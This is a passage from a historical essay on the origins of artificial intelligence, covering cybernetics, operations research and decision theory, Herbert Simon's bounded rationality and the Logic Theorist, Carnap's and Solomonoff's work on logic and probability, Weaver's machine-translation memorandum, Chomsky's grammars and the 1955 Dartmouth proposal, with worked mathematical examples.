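In their textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), Buchanan, Pai, the computer scientist Yi Ma and colleagues trace the origin of machine intelligence to Wiener's cybernetics. In their view, the cyberneticians wanted to reproduce the intelligence of animals, which learn from feedback, whereas the founders of AI wanted to reproduce abstraction, language and deduction. They think recent work on recognition, prediction and generation is closer to the first aim, and they would call the present period a "Renaissance of Cybernetics". They concede that Wiener had no clear method for combining his mechanisms into a complete intelligent system.

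Their chronology is less reliable. They write that "Wiener's Cybernetics program" inspired McCulloch and Pitts in 1943, but they date Wiener's book to 1948. Even if the programme began with "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology", that paper appeared in January 1943, when McCulloch and Pitts had already worked together for about a year. McCulloch's psychons and Pitts's equal time steps were older still, and their paper cites nothing by Wiener. McCulloch knew about the teleology paper by May 1943, so it may have influenced the remarks on purposive nets at the end of his paper with Pitts, but there is no sign that it inspired the model neuron.

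Buchanan and colleagues also count Turing among those whom Wiener's programme influenced, although Turing had described his machine in 1936. Husbands says instead that Turing and Craik influenced the American group. The dates support him on Turing, but Craik's book came out only in 1943, the same year as the first papers of cybernetics. The textbook also calls the perceptron the first physically built neural network, but Minsky's machine was running in 1951. Because it starts with Wiener, the textbook leaves out Hull, whose first learning machine came fourteen years before "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology".

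## The view that AI came from operations research and the study of decisions

While Wiener was trying to predict the paths of enemy aircraft, other scientists were helping commanders get more out of the weapons they already had. This was the beginning of operations research. In the fourth account of AI's origins, operations research led to AI through Herbert Simon, an American political scientist and economist, and Allen Newell, a former graduate student of mathematics. Both studied how people in organisations make decisions. With the programmer Cliff Shaw, they wrote the Logic Theorist, one of the first working AI programs. Simon maintained that they would not have seen how to write it without that earlier work.

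### How large should a convoy be?

Morse and Kimball (1951), in *Methods of Operations Research*, begin with a queue of soldiers waiting to clean their mess kits. The camp had two tubs for washing and two for rinsing, but washing took three times as long. An analyst suggested using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing, and on most days the queue disappeared.

Convoys were a more serious problem. *Convoying and Escorting of Shipping*, an American analysis of the submarine war, covers 114 convoys that crossed the western North Atlantic between July 1942 and March 1943, when submarines sank 160 ships there. The last column below is a rough calculation from the midpoint of each size range. The losses exclude ships that had fallen behind.

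| Merchant ships in convoy | Average number of escorts | Ships sunk per convoy | Approximate share sunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–29 | 6.5 | 0.9 | 4.6% |
| 30–49 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 2.5% |
| 50–69 | 6.8 | 1.0 | 1.7% |

A convoy lost about one ship whatever its size, so each ship in the largest convoys faced only about a third of the danger. Losses per convoy alone would have suggested that size made no difference. Morse and Kimball thought choosing the right measure often solved much of the problem. They report that the authorities increased the average size of convoys after seeing similar figures.

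In Britain the physicist Patrick Blackett reached the same conclusion, which contradicted Royal Navy doctrine. According to the Naval Submarine League, he made his recommendation only after asking himself which size of convoy he would want his children to sail in.

This work involved no theory of thinking. The analysts measured an operation and left the decision to an officer. To get from this work to AI, someone had to study how the officer made decisions.

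### The air-defence station at RAND

*Simulation in RAND's System Research Laboratory* (Chapman, 1957) explains that analysts usually allowed for human error by applying a "degradation factor" to a system's predicted performance. RAND set up the laboratory in 1951 to find out what people in such systems actually did. *SDC Documents 1950 1957* lists the first staff as three psychologists and Newell.

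Newell had studied game theory at Princeton with the economist Oskar Morgenstern, but left for RAND after a year. Laird and Rosenbloom (1992), in *In Pursuit of Mind*, describe the laboratory's full-scale copy of an air-defence station, where crews decided whether to send up planes to investigate radar sightings. Newell and Shaw simulated the radar by programming a calculating machine to produce maps of blips on an ordinary printer. The laboratory recorded the crews' telephone calls and analysed how they reached their decisions.

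Simon joined as a consultant in 1952. All three men learned from the printed maps that a computer could handle symbols as well as numbers. In the summer of 1954, while driving to watch an air exercise, Newell and Simon discussed using a computer to simulate how the airmen made decisions.

Simon later stressed this background in letters to two psychologists, which Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote at length in *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*. He wrote that the first people to use computers as models of thought were already trying to describe decision makers as information processors, in the organisation studies at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh and in the air-defence experiments at RAND. Without that stimulus, he expected, "we would have been just as blind as the engineers and mathematicians". He added that Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy, who proposed the Dartmouth workshop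 with two colleagues, independently had the idea of modelling symbolic processes but took formal logic as their model and had no glimpse of heuristic search.

Simon was writing about forty years later and had a personal stake in the answer. His remark also fits Minsky badly, since Minsky's 1951 machine learned from rewards and did not use formal logic. Newell remembered a different turning point, in November 1954, when he heard Oliver Selfridge describe a program that learned to recognise patterns and decided at once to work on intelligent machines. Laird and Rosenbloom write that until then he had expected to stay in organisational science. The air-defence work prepared Newell for the idea, but research closer to cybernetics prompted his decision.

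### The mathematics of the best choice

Operations research and economics also had a mathematical theory of decisions. Its basic rule is to maximise expected utility, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adding the results, and choosing the action with the highest total. Suppose an officer sees a radar blip that has a 10 per cent chance of being a bomber, which will do 100 units of damage unless fighters stop it, and that sending fighters means a loss of 5 units. Ignoring the blip means an average loss of 10 units, so the officer should send the fighters. If the chance is 2 per cent, the average loss from ignoring it is 2 units, and the fighters should stay on the ground.

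Game theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern set out in a 1944 book, deals with decisions whose results also depend on what an opponent chooses. For example, a convoy can sail north or south, and a submarine can wait on either route. The convoy loses four ships if they meet in the north, two if they meet in the south, and none otherwise. A convoy that always sails south will lose two ships once the enemy notices. If its commander chooses at random and goes north one time in three, the average loss is 4/3 ships wherever the submarine waits, and no other plan guarantees a smaller average.

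Linear programming finds the best use of limited resources when costs and benefits are proportional to quantities. A workshop has 10 hours of labour and 7 sheets of metal. Product A needs one hour and one sheet and earns 3 pounds, while product B needs two hours and one sheet and earns 4. Making only A earns 21 pounds and making only B earns 20, but making four of A and three of B uses all the labour and metal and earns 24. The best plan always lies at a corner of the range of possible plans, where limits meet. In 1947 the American mathematician George Dantzig devised a method that moves from corner to corner until no neighbouring corner is better.

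### Dynamic programming

Many decisions come in sequence, and a choice that looks good now can lead to bad ones later. Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, developed dynamic programming in the early 1950s to solve such problems by working backwards from the last decision.

Suppose that a driver must get from A to G as cheaply as possible. The first stop is B or C and the second is D or E. The roads cost as follows:

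- A to B costs 2, and A to C costs 3.
- B to D costs 7, and B to E costs 6.
- C to D costs 2, and C to E costs 5.
- D to G costs 3, and E to G costs 1.

Let V(s) be the lowest cost of reaching G from town s, and c(s, s′) the cost of the road from s to the next town, s′. Bellman's equation is

V(s) = the minimum, over all next towns s′, of c(s, s′) + V(s′).

| Town | Options | Lowest cost to G | Best next town |
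|---|---|---|---|
| D | 3 | 3 | G |
| E | 1 | 1 | G |
| B | via D, 7 + 3 = 10; via E, 6 + 1 = 7 | 7 | E |
| C | via D, 2 + 3 = 5; via E, 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 | D |
| A | via B, 2 + 7 = 9; via C, 3 + 5 = 8 | 8 | C |

The best route is A, C, D, G, at a cost of 8. A driver who took the cheapest road at each town would go through B and E and pay 9. Bellman's method saves little work on a map this small, but the saving grows quickly as stops are added. With twenty stops on the way and two towns to choose from at each, there are more than a million routes, and the method needs only 78 additions to find the best one.

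The method requires a complete map with all its costs. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the rewards and costs of its own actions, does not. The program starts with guesses for V and corrects them as it goes. If its guesses are 9 units from C to G and 3 from D to G, and it drives from C to D at a cost of 2, its new estimate for C is 2 + 3 = 5. A program that moves each guess halfway towards the new estimate changes 9 to 7. It can therefore learn from a single road, before it reaches G, whereas Minsky's machine had to wait for a reward.

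In 1989 the British researcher Christopher Watkins made the link with Bellman explicit in a widely used method called Q-learning. Reinforcement learning therefore comes from both operations research and the psychology of trial and error. But the two came together decades after AI began, so Bellman's equation matters more to the history of AI's later methods than to the history of its founding.

### Good enough

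Simon reached AI by rejecting much of this mathematics. As a young man he studied how the recreation department in Milwaukee, his home town, divided its budget. He tried to apply the economists' theory that people maximise utility and concluded that it "was hopeless", as Gigerenzer and Goldstein quote him. The managers instead took last year's budget and made small changes.

In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), Simon treated an organisation as a system for making decisions. No manager can list every option and foresee every consequence. An organisation makes these decisions manageable by dividing a large goal into smaller ones and giving each member a few facts, some rules and a narrow range of choices. A fire department's goal of reducing losses from fire, for example, becomes one officer's task of placing hydrants.

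He called this limited kind of reasoning bounded rationality. In the mid-1950s he proposed that people choose under such limits by satisficing, which means setting a standard and taking the first option that meets it. Suppose that someone selling a house wants at least £200,000 and receives weekly offers of £180,000, £195,000 and £205,000. The seller accepts the third, even though an offer of £220,000 would have come the next week. To get the best price, the seller would need to know which offers were still to come, or at least how likely they were. If no offer is high enough for months, the seller lowers the standard.

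Simon wanted "a less God-like, and more rat-like, picture of the chooser". Normand connects this phrase with the Logic Theorist in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*. The program also satisficed, since it stopped at the first proof it found without checking for a shorter one.

### How people solve problems

Simon and Newell needed a rule for when to stop searching and a way to decide where to look. For the second, they could draw on psychologists who had studied thinking step by step.

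Otto Selz, a German psychologist, argued in the 1910s and 1920s that thinking is more than a chain of associations. If "dog" only brought to mind associated words, a person asked for a broader category might as easily say "cat" as "animal". Selz held that the task creates an outline with a gap, and that people apply methods they have learned for filling such gaps. Karl Duncker, another German psychologist, asked people to think aloud while solving problems and found that they did so by repeatedly restating the problem.

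Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychologist who built on Selz's work, used the same technique with chess players. In a study published in 1946, he found that grandmasters noticed the promising moves sooner than good club players did, but did not consider many more moves or look much further ahead. Newell, Shaw and Simon tried to imitate players like these in the chess program they wrote in 1957 and 1958.

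Heuristics were also the subject of *How to Solve It* (1945), by George Pólya, a Hungarian mathematician who taught Newell at Stanford. One of Pólya's problems is to measure six quarts of water with a nine-quart pail and a four-quart pail. It helps to work backwards. The last step could be to pour three quarts out of the full nine-quart pail, which is possible if the smaller pail already holds one quart. Filling the larger pail and pouring off four quarts twice leaves one quart.

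Gigerenzer and Goldstein trace Newell's contribution to heuristic search to Pólya, while Laird and Rosenbloom are more cautious. Although Newell took every course Pólya taught, he and his colleagues did not cite Pólya in their early work, and Newell later noted the lack of any explicit influence. He could easily have absorbed Pólya's approach without remembering where it came from, but there is no direct evidence that he did.

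### The Logic Theorist

In early 1955 Newell moved to Pittsburgh to work with Simon. They and Shaw planned a program that would reason about geometry, then switched to propositional logic, partly because Simon owned a copy of *Principia Mathematica*. Simon worked through the method by hand on December 15, 1955. Before the computer version was ready, his wife, his children and several graduate students acted it out, each playing one part of the program.

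The Logic Theorist started with the axioms of *Principia* and a theorem to prove. It had three main methods:

- In substitution, it looked for an axiom or an earlier theorem that would become the goal if other expressions replaced its letters.
- In detachment, it looked for a known theorem of the form "if X then the goal" and tried to prove X.
- In chaining, when the goal was "if X then Z", it looked for a known theorem "if X then Y" and tried to prove "if Y then Z", or did the same from the other end.

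Theorem 2.45 of *Principia* states that if "p or q" is false, then p is false. With an arrow for "if … then", the goal is

not (p or q) → not p.

Substitution fails, so the program tries detachment. Theorem 2.16 is

(a → b) → (not b → not a).

If a stands for p and b for "p or q", the right-hand side is exactly the goal. It is then enough to prove the left-hand side,

p → (p or q),

and this is Theorem 2.2, which the program already has. Read in the opposite order, the steps form an ordinary proof. The program replaced a hard problem with an easier one, much as an organisation turns a large goal into smaller tasks.

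The Logic Theorist's first proof on a computer, on August 9, 1956, was of theorem 2.01 in *Principia Mathematica*, (p → not p) → not p. The proof needed only substitution. *Principia* treats "if p then q" as short for "not p, or q", so the theorem is the axiom "(p or p) → p" with "not p" in place of p.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of Principia Mathematica when given them in order. Newell, Shaw and Simon compared it with a procedure that would produce every possible proof in turn. They called this the British Museum algorithm, after the joke that monkeys with typewriters would eventually write all the books in that museum. If ten steps are possible at each stage, there are a million ways to take six steps. If rules of thumb reduce the ten to two, only 64 remain, but the right step may be among the eight that the program ignores.

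There was an alternative to both rules of thumb and exhaustive search, because a truth table can decide whether any formula of propositional logic is a theorem. In 1958 the logician Hao Wang wrote a program that used a systematic method of this sort, and it proved all of the roughly 200 theorems of propositional logic in *Principia* in a few minutes of computing. The Logic Theorist was soon obsolete as a way to prove such theorems. Simon answered that he and Newell had wanted to simulate human problem solving, not merely to show that a computer could solve hard problems.

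### "The next advance in operations research"

Simon presented this work on November 14, 1957, at the banquet of the operations researchers' society in Pittsburgh. He wrote the address with Newell, and it was published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. In the extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), Simon distinguished two kinds of problem. A well-structured problem has an explicit, numerical goal and a known method that will solve it in practice. Planning a factory's production can be a well-structured problem. An executive drafting a policy on sick leave has an ill-structured one, because he "is searching for words, not numbers". Simon told his audience that their methods had done more for "the production-scheduling clerk" than for the board of directors, and that heuristic programs could now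 begin on the harder problems.

Simon also joked that the real inventor of the computer was the economist Adam Smith, as Conversable Economist's *How Adam Smith's Idea of the Division of Labor Led to the Digital Computer* (2019) recounts. Around the time of the French Revolution, Gaspard de Prony read Smith on pin-making and organised the calculation of mathematical tables in the same way. A few mathematicians chose the formulas, and seventy or eighty unskilled workers did the additions and subtractions. Prony's workshop gave Charles Babbage the idea of a calculating machine. Gigerenzer and Goldstein see the same pattern in the family and students who acted out the Logic Theorist. When they suggested this to Simon, he replied that he had never thought of the parallel, so it cannot have given him the idea.

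Simon made four forecasts for the next ten years:

| Forecast for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | None had by 1967. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, a question about Boolean algebra open since the 1930s |
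| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Computers were composing by 1957, but critics had not accepted the results in this way by 1967 |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or qualitative statements about programs | This had not happened by 1967. Such theories spread more widely only in the 1970s |

Bellman objected in a letter to the journal that it was "irresponsible" to say that machines think, learn and create without explaining those words. Simon and Newell (1958) answered in their *Letter to the Editor* that they had used the words to mean "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

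The chess forecast failed. Simon had expected programs to win by using the strategies of human experts, but one of Deep Blue's programmers said that it played "through sheer speed of calculation". AlphaZero, which Google built in 2017, started with only the rules and learned chess by reinforcement from millions of games against itself. In chess, operations research has had more lasting success through the mathematics of decisions, which Simon thought people could not follow, than through his studies of how people decide.

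### What an origin can explain

Historians have made a broader case than Simon's. In *Animo nullius*, Penn (2023) traces part of AI's theory to capitalism, "not neurophysiology". He points out that Simon borrowed from the study of administration, on the assumption that decision making in large organisations had not changed for "at least four thousand years". Hunter Heyck, Simon's biographer, argued in a 2008 article subtitled "Herbert Simon and the Bureaucratic Mind" that Simon's experience of bureaucracies shaped how he understood the computer.

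This view fits Simon well but is less convincing for the rest of the field. Penn's doctoral thesis, *Inventing Intelligence* (2020), examines four founders and connects only Simon with management science and operations research. It links McCarthy to automatic programming and Minsky to cybernetics. Penn traces Rosenblatt's perceptron to Friedrich Hayek's economics, but the Hayek book Rosenblatt cited, *The Sensory Order*, is about how the nervous system classifies sensations. In *Histories of artificial intelligence*, Ali, Dick and colleagues go further and place AI in a "Management Age" that began in the 1500s, but a cause that old can hardly explain why AI appeared in the 1950s.

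There is also the philosophical objection that where a theory came from does not determine what it says, let alone whether it is true. Theorem 2.45 follows from Theorems 2.16 and 2.2 regardless of whether Simon studied city budgets. The philosopher Karl Popper held that how someone discovers a theory is irrelevant to its logical analysis. Newell, Shaw and Simon set a similar standard in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), where they wrote that a theory should predict how a problem solver performs on given tasks and explain which processes are at work. Researchers can check that by watching people solve problems, without knowing anything about air defence.

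Gigerenzer and Goldstein disagree with Popper, arguing that a tool that inspires a theory also supplies its language and affects which data researchers collect and how they test the theory. As an example, they quote Simon on a model of human memory that he built with a colleague. The model learned one thing at a time, and Simon explained that since computers work serially, "it was natural to hypothesize the same seriality in human beings". The theory's origin did affect its content here, but the influence came from the computer, not from an organisation, where many people work at once.

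Bounded rationality is a better example for the organisational account. Almost thirty years after *Administrative Behavior*, Newell and Simon (1976) described a problem solver with limited resources that generates possible solutions until one passes a test. For such a system, intelligence consists in "making wise choices of what to do next". This is satisficing with a rule for where to look first. Someone who began with formal logic would have had less reason to build these limits into the definition of intelligence, because whether a proof exists does not depend on how long it takes to find.

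## What philosophy and linguistics contributed

The Logic Theorist put into practice an idea about three centuries old, that reasoning is a form of calculation. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that reason is "nothing but reckoning", by which he meant adding and subtracting names. In an example he gave later, someone sees a distant shape and thinks "body", sees it move and adds "living", then hears it speak and adds "rational". The sum is "human being". Hobbes gave no rules for telling a correct sum from a wrong one.

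In 1679 the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz tried to use arithmetic to supply rules for reasoning. He gave each simple concept a number and multiplied the numbers to combine concepts. If "animal" is 2 and "rational" is 3, then "human", meaning "rational animal", is 6, and "all humans are animals" is true because 6 is divisible by 2. Leibniz hoped that philosophers who disagreed would one day sit down and say "let us calculate".

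Leibniz's scheme has trouble with statements such as "no humans are stones". Suppose that "human" is 6, "stone" is 5, and "doctor" is 42, which is 6 times 7 for "medically trained". Since 6 is not divisible by 5 or 42, not all humans are stones and not all humans are doctors. But some humans are doctors and none are stones, and the arithmetic does not show this difference. Leibniz tried to fix this by giving each concept a pair of numbers. He never found the list of simple concepts he needed, and he had nothing like Frege's later notation for "all" and "some". Most of his papers on logic remained unpublished long after his death, so Boole developed his algebra without them. Wiener later named Leibniz the patron saint of cybernetics, but Hobbes and Leibniz were forerunners of AI rather than sources for it.

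### Carnap's logical syntax

Rudolf Carnap was a German philosopher and a leading logical positivist. The logical positivists held that only logic or observation can settle a meaningful question. In *Logical Syntax of Language*, published in German in 1934 and in English in 1937, Carnap proposed to study languages purely as systems of symbols. Such a language has formation rules, which determine which strings of symbols are sentences, and transformation rules, which determine which sentences follow from others.

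Neither kind of rule mentions meaning. Carnap's example was "Pirots karulize elatically". Readers who know only that the words are a plural noun, a verb and an adverb can tell that it is a sentence. If they also learn that A is a pirot, they can infer that A karulizes elatically. Carnap thought people were free to build whatever logic they liked, as long as they stated its rules.

McCulloch and Pitts based the notation of their 1943 paper on Language II, the richer of Carnap's two model languages. This suited them because Carnap referred to places by number instead of by name, as in "position 3 is blue". By reading the numbers as time steps, they could write "neuron 1 fires at step 3". Carnap also had signs for "at some position up to n" and "at every position up to n", which they used to describe memory in loops of neurons. To state theorems about whole classes of formulas, they used the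 symbols Carnap had printed in German type, but set them in boldface.

Carnap's notation was convenient but not essential, since Kleene later reached stronger results without it. McCulloch and Pitts adopted Carnap's formation rules but not his transformation rules, which is why Fitch complained that their calculus lacked rules of inference. Their claim that mental events obey the relations of logic cannot have come from Carnap, because he kept logic separate from psychology.

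### Carnap's students and colleagues

Carnap taught at the University of Chicago from 1936, and several people who later became important in AI knew him there. His influence is clearest in Pitts, who supplied the Carnapian terminology of the 1943 paper.

The evidence for Simon is much thinner. In *Herbert Simon*, an autobiographical note for the Nobel Foundation, he recalled studying logic with Carnap and mathematical biophysics with Rashevsky, but this doesn't show that he used what he learned. Wikiwand's encyclopedia article *Administrative Behavior* lists Carnap among the philosophers who influenced Simon and reports that Simon called his approach logical positivism. In the book of that name, he separated statements of fact, which can be true or false, from statements of value, which cannot. Many positivists drew this distinction, and Simon applied it to managers. The Logic Theorist used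 standard logic, which he could have learned from any good teacher.

Ray Solomonoff, who studied physics at Chicago after the war and attended the Dartmouth workshop, called his own method "essentially that of Rudolf Carnap" in *Notes on Scientific Method*. He was referring to Carnap's later book, *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), which represented each possible universe as a long string of symbols and gave every string a probability. To predict the next symbol, one compares the probabilities of the strings that continue the observed one.

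With two symbols and a length of three there are eight strings. The function Carnap favoured in 1950 gives an equal share to each possible number of 1s (none, one, two or three), then divides each share equally among the arrangements. The string 111 gets the whole of its quarter, while 110 has to share a quarter with 101 and 011 and gets a twelfth. After 11, the probability of another 1 is therefore

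(1/4) ÷ (1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

Because this function only counts symbols, it misses patterns in their order. After 01010101 it gives 0 and 1 equal chances, although the pattern suggests that 0 should come next. Solomonoff kept Carnap's strings and replaced the function. In his 1960 theory, called algorithmic probability, each program that makes a universal Turing machine produce a string adds to that string's probability. A program N binary digits long adds 2 to the power −N, so a ten-digit program adds 1/1,024 and a twenty-digit program adds about a millionth. Strings with a simple pattern have short programs and so get high probabilities. Nobody can calculate these probabilities exactly, because some programs never finish.

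In a 1952 report, Carnap and the Israeli logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel measured the information in a statement by how many possible cases it rules out. The truth table for A and B has four rows. "A AND B" rules out three of them and "A OR B" rules out one, so if the rows are equally likely, their information contents are 3/4 and 1/4. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had hired Bar-Hillel in 1951 to study machine translation.

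### Weaver's memorandum

Hutchins (1999), in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*, traces Bar-Hillel's appointment to a paper that Warren Weaver sent to about thirty acquaintances. Weaver, a mathematician, directed natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation and had supervised several hundred mathematicians in wartime operations research. In 1947 he had asked Wiener whether a computer could translate, and Wiener replied that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague.

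In *Translation*, Weaver made several suggestions for machine translation. One was to settle the meaning of an ambiguous word by looking at the N words on either side of it. "Fast" can mean "rapid" or "motionless", and a reader who sees one word at a time cannot tell which. Another was to treat Russian as English written in code. A third was to translate through a "real but as yet undiscovered universal language" that underlies all the others.

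He found a more general reason for hope in the work of McCulloch and Pitts. By his account, they had proved that a robot or computer with "regenerative loops of a certain formal character" can deduce any legitimate conclusion from a finite set of premises. He granted that style and emotion lie outside logic, but argued that insofar as written language expresses logic, the theorem "assures one that the problem is at least formally solvable".

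McCulloch and Pitts had proved no such theorem. Their theorems describe which patterns of past input a neuron can signal. The paper comes closest in its unproved remark about nets with a tape. Such a net could search through all possible proofs, as a Turing machine can, but Weaver does not mention the tape.

The inference would fail even if the theorem were real, because translation is not deduction. A machine given "the boat moves quickly" can deduce that the boat moves, and one given "the boat is firmly tied" can deduce that it does not. But if the text says "the boat is fast", the machine cannot determine by logic alone which of these premises it has been given. Weaver could reply that a dictionary, a grammar and facts about boats would supply the missing premises. The difficulty would then be writing those premises, and a theorem about deduction does not help with that.

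In 1960 Bar-Hillel argued that translation requires knowledge of facts about the world. His example was a story in which a boy finds his lost toy box and "the box was in the pen". A reader knows that the pen must be a playpen because a box does not fit inside a writing pen. Bar-Hillel concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. He was wrong, but the systems that succeeded learned from enormous amounts of text, an approach closer to Weaver's proposal to study words statistically in context than to Weaver's argument from logic.

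The analogy with codes had a simpler flaw, which is that deciphering a message does not translate it. One of Weaver's own stories illustrates this. During the war, a mathematician deciphered a message without knowing that it was in Turkish. He recovered the letters almost perfectly but thought he had failed because he could not read the result.

Hutchins considers the memorandum probably the most influential publication in early machine translation. People took up Weaver's ideas about context, and Bar-Hillel held the first conference on machine translation in June 1952. Hutchins doesn't name anyone who built on the supposed theorem.

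### Rewriting rules and word classes

Translation by machine required an exact description of grammar, and two earlier lines of work made one possible. Emil Post, the American logician who had helped to popularize truth tables, reduced formal proof to the rewriting of strings. In his systems one starts with a given string and repeatedly replaces parts of it according to fixed rules. For example, let Z be the starting string, with two rules:

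- Replace Z with ab.
- Replace Z with aZb.

Using the second rule twice and then the first turns Z into aZb, then aaZbb, then aaabbb. Post showed that systems of sufficiently general rewriting rules can produce any set of strings that a Turing machine can list.

Zellig Harris, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, worked from recorded speech and text instead of axioms. He grouped words by the contexts in which they occur, relying on meaning as little as possible. "Dog" and "fox" belong together because either can fill the gap in "the ___ barked". He also looked for regular relations between sentences, such as the relation between an active sentence and its passive form.

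In *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956), Noam Chomsky, a student of Harris, treated a grammar as a theory that must predict new sentences, not just classify old ones. He took a language to be a set of strings and its grammar to be a finite device that produces exactly those strings. He cited Harris but not Post, though his bibliography included a logic textbook by Paul Rosenbloom that explains Post's systems. In *On certain formal properties of grammars* (1959), he acknowledged Post as the source of the technical term "generate".

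### Chomsky's three models

The simplest of the 1956 models is the finite-state grammar, which produces a sentence from left to right as it moves between a fixed number of states. One of Chomsky's examples has three states, starting in state 0 and finishing when it returns there.

| State | Symbol written | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a | 1 |
| 1 | b | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 |
| 0 | c | 2 |
| 2 | b | 2 |
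| 2 | c | 0 |

This grammar produces aa, aba, abba and so on, and likewise cc, cbc and cbbc, but never abbc. The last symbol always matches the first, however many b's come between them. A model that chooses each symbol based only on the previous ten cannot ensure this, because after ten or more b's the first symbol is no longer among those ten. Finite-state grammars produce exactly the sets of strings that Kleene had called regular.

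A finite-state grammar cannot produce exactly the nested pattern ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on, in which each string has as many b's as a's. If a grammar with three states produced the first four strings, it would have to be in the same state after the last a in at least two of them. If those two were ab and aaabbb, the grammar could also begin as it does for aaabbb and end as it does for ab, producing aaab, which is not in the pattern. A grammar with more states would fail in the same way on longer strings.

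English has nested patterns too. "If" needs a later "then", "either" needs a later "or", and a speaker can put one pair inside the other: "If either the dog barks or the baby cries, then the neighbours complain." Chomsky concluded that no finite-state grammar can describe English.

Chomsky accepted that a finite-state grammar could cover sentences of limited length, which are the only ones people speak. But he argued that it would be too complicated to be useful, since m separate dependencies of this kind require at least 2 to the power m states. This counts against finite-state grammars as descriptions of a language but not against McCulloch–Pitts nets as models of a speaker, because a net of only ten units has 1,024 states, the minimum for ten dependencies.

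Chomsky's phrase-structure grammars use rewriting rules, so they handle nesting easily. Post's example above is such a grammar. For English, a rule might replace "Sentence" with a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and further rules replace those until only words remain. Chomsky compared the sequence of replacements to a proof. These grammars can also explain some ambiguities. "They are flying planes" has two derivations, one that groups "flying planes" as a phrase and one that groups "are flying".

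Chomsky did not know whether phrase structure could cover all of English, but he thought the resulting description would be clumsy. He therefore added transformations, which rearrange whole sentences. One transformation turns "the man ate the food" into "the food was eaten by the man". Transformations also explain why "the shooting of the hunters" has two meanings, since it can come from "hunters shoot" or from "they shoot the hunters".

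Chomsky dismissed statistics as irrelevant to grammar. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in reverse are not, though probably no two of the words had ever occurred together. He inferred that no model based on word frequencies could tell the two apart. That inference holds only if the model treats every unseen pair alike. In 2000 the computer scientist Fernando Pereira trained a simple statistical model that sorted words into classes, and it rated Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times more probable than the reversed one.

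### The MIT symposium of September 1956

Chomsky presented these models on September 11, 1956, at a symposium on information theory at MIT. In *The cognitive revolution*, the psychologist George Miller (2003) called that day the "moment of conception" of cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by several disciplines. Newell and Simon opened the morning with a talk on the Logic Theorist. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM, one of the organizers of the Dartmouth workshop, then reported a test of Hebb's theory of cell groups, run on the largest computer available. Victor Yngve, who led MIT's work on machine translation, discussed syntax. Miller described how people get around the limits of short-term memory.

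George Miller left the 1956 Symposium on Information Theory at MIT with a conviction, "more intuitive than rational", that psychology, linguistics and computer simulation were parts of a larger whole. He wrote this nearly fifty years later and admitted that nobody at the time thought anything special had happened. He also had an interest in this account, because in 1977 he had persuaded the Sloan Foundation to fund cognitive science by arguing that AI was only part of a much larger movement.

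The symposium brought together finished work. The Logic Theorist was already running, and its ideas about search came from other fields. Chomsky's paper cites neither AI research nor McCulloch and Pitts, although they worked in the same MIT laboratory as he did. He worked there partly because of machine translation, and Yngve, Applegate and colleagues list him as a member of their group in *Mechanical Translation*. Weaver's memorandum thus helped create a place for the new linguistics, but there is little sign that linguistics shaped the founding of AI. Grace Solomonoff (2026), in *Ray Solomonoff and The New Probability*, names the main participants planned for Dartmouth, and none was a linguist.

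Her husband, Solomonoff, is the best candidate for a link. *An Inductive Inference Machine* (Solomonoff 1956), a report he circulated at Dartmouth, described a machine that would learn arithmetic from worked examples by finding small patterns of digits that predict the missing ones. He wrote that he had earlier approached AI by working on the problem of answering questions in English. In a preface, he added that a fuller version of the machine could probably learn from examples alone to recognize grammatical sentences, as defined by Chomsky's best approximation to English. But he didn't send that preface to Simon until December 28, months after the workshop and the symposium.

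Chomsky's grammars mattered more to him afterwards. Grace Solomonoff writes that he saw them as a way to solve Carnap's problem of choosing a language for describing the world, and that he added probabilities to them. If each of the two rules for Z has a probability of 1/2, then ab has a probability of 1/2, aabb of 1/4 and aaabbb of 1/8, so strings that need more steps are less likely. She calls this the breakthrough that led to algorithmic probability in 1960. By then the field of AI had existed for four years, and most of its researchers preferred logic to probability.

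## Whether AI's founders drew on the 1943 paper

If AI grew out of theories of the brain, its founders should have made some use of McCulloch and Pitts's work, but they could have done without it if the field grew out of computing or the study of decisions. The best evidence is what the founders wrote in 1955 and 1956, before they had a history of the field to defend.

### The Dartmouth proposal

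John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College, had the idea for the workshop. In June 1955 he and Shannon discussed it with Robert Morison of the Rockefeller Foundation, according to Wikiwand's *Dartmouth workshop*. That August, Minsky and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM joined them in submitting *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), which asked for $13,500 so that ten people could work together for two months. The proposal started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be "so precisely described that a machine can ...".

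The Dartmouth proposal conjectured that every feature of intelligence could in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. This resembles von Neumann's reading of the 1943 paper, except that he had doubted whether anyone could describe an ability such as vision so precisely. The organisers need not have taken the idea from him, since Shannon had said much the same about relays in 1938. They argued that if a machine can do a job, a programmer can make a computer simulate that machine. This is the principle of Turing's universal machine, though they did not mention him there.

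The proposal lists seven topics:

1. Automatic computers, where the main obstacle was a lack of good programs, not of speed or memory.
2. Language, on the speculation that much of thought consists of manipulating words by rules of reasoning and conjecture.
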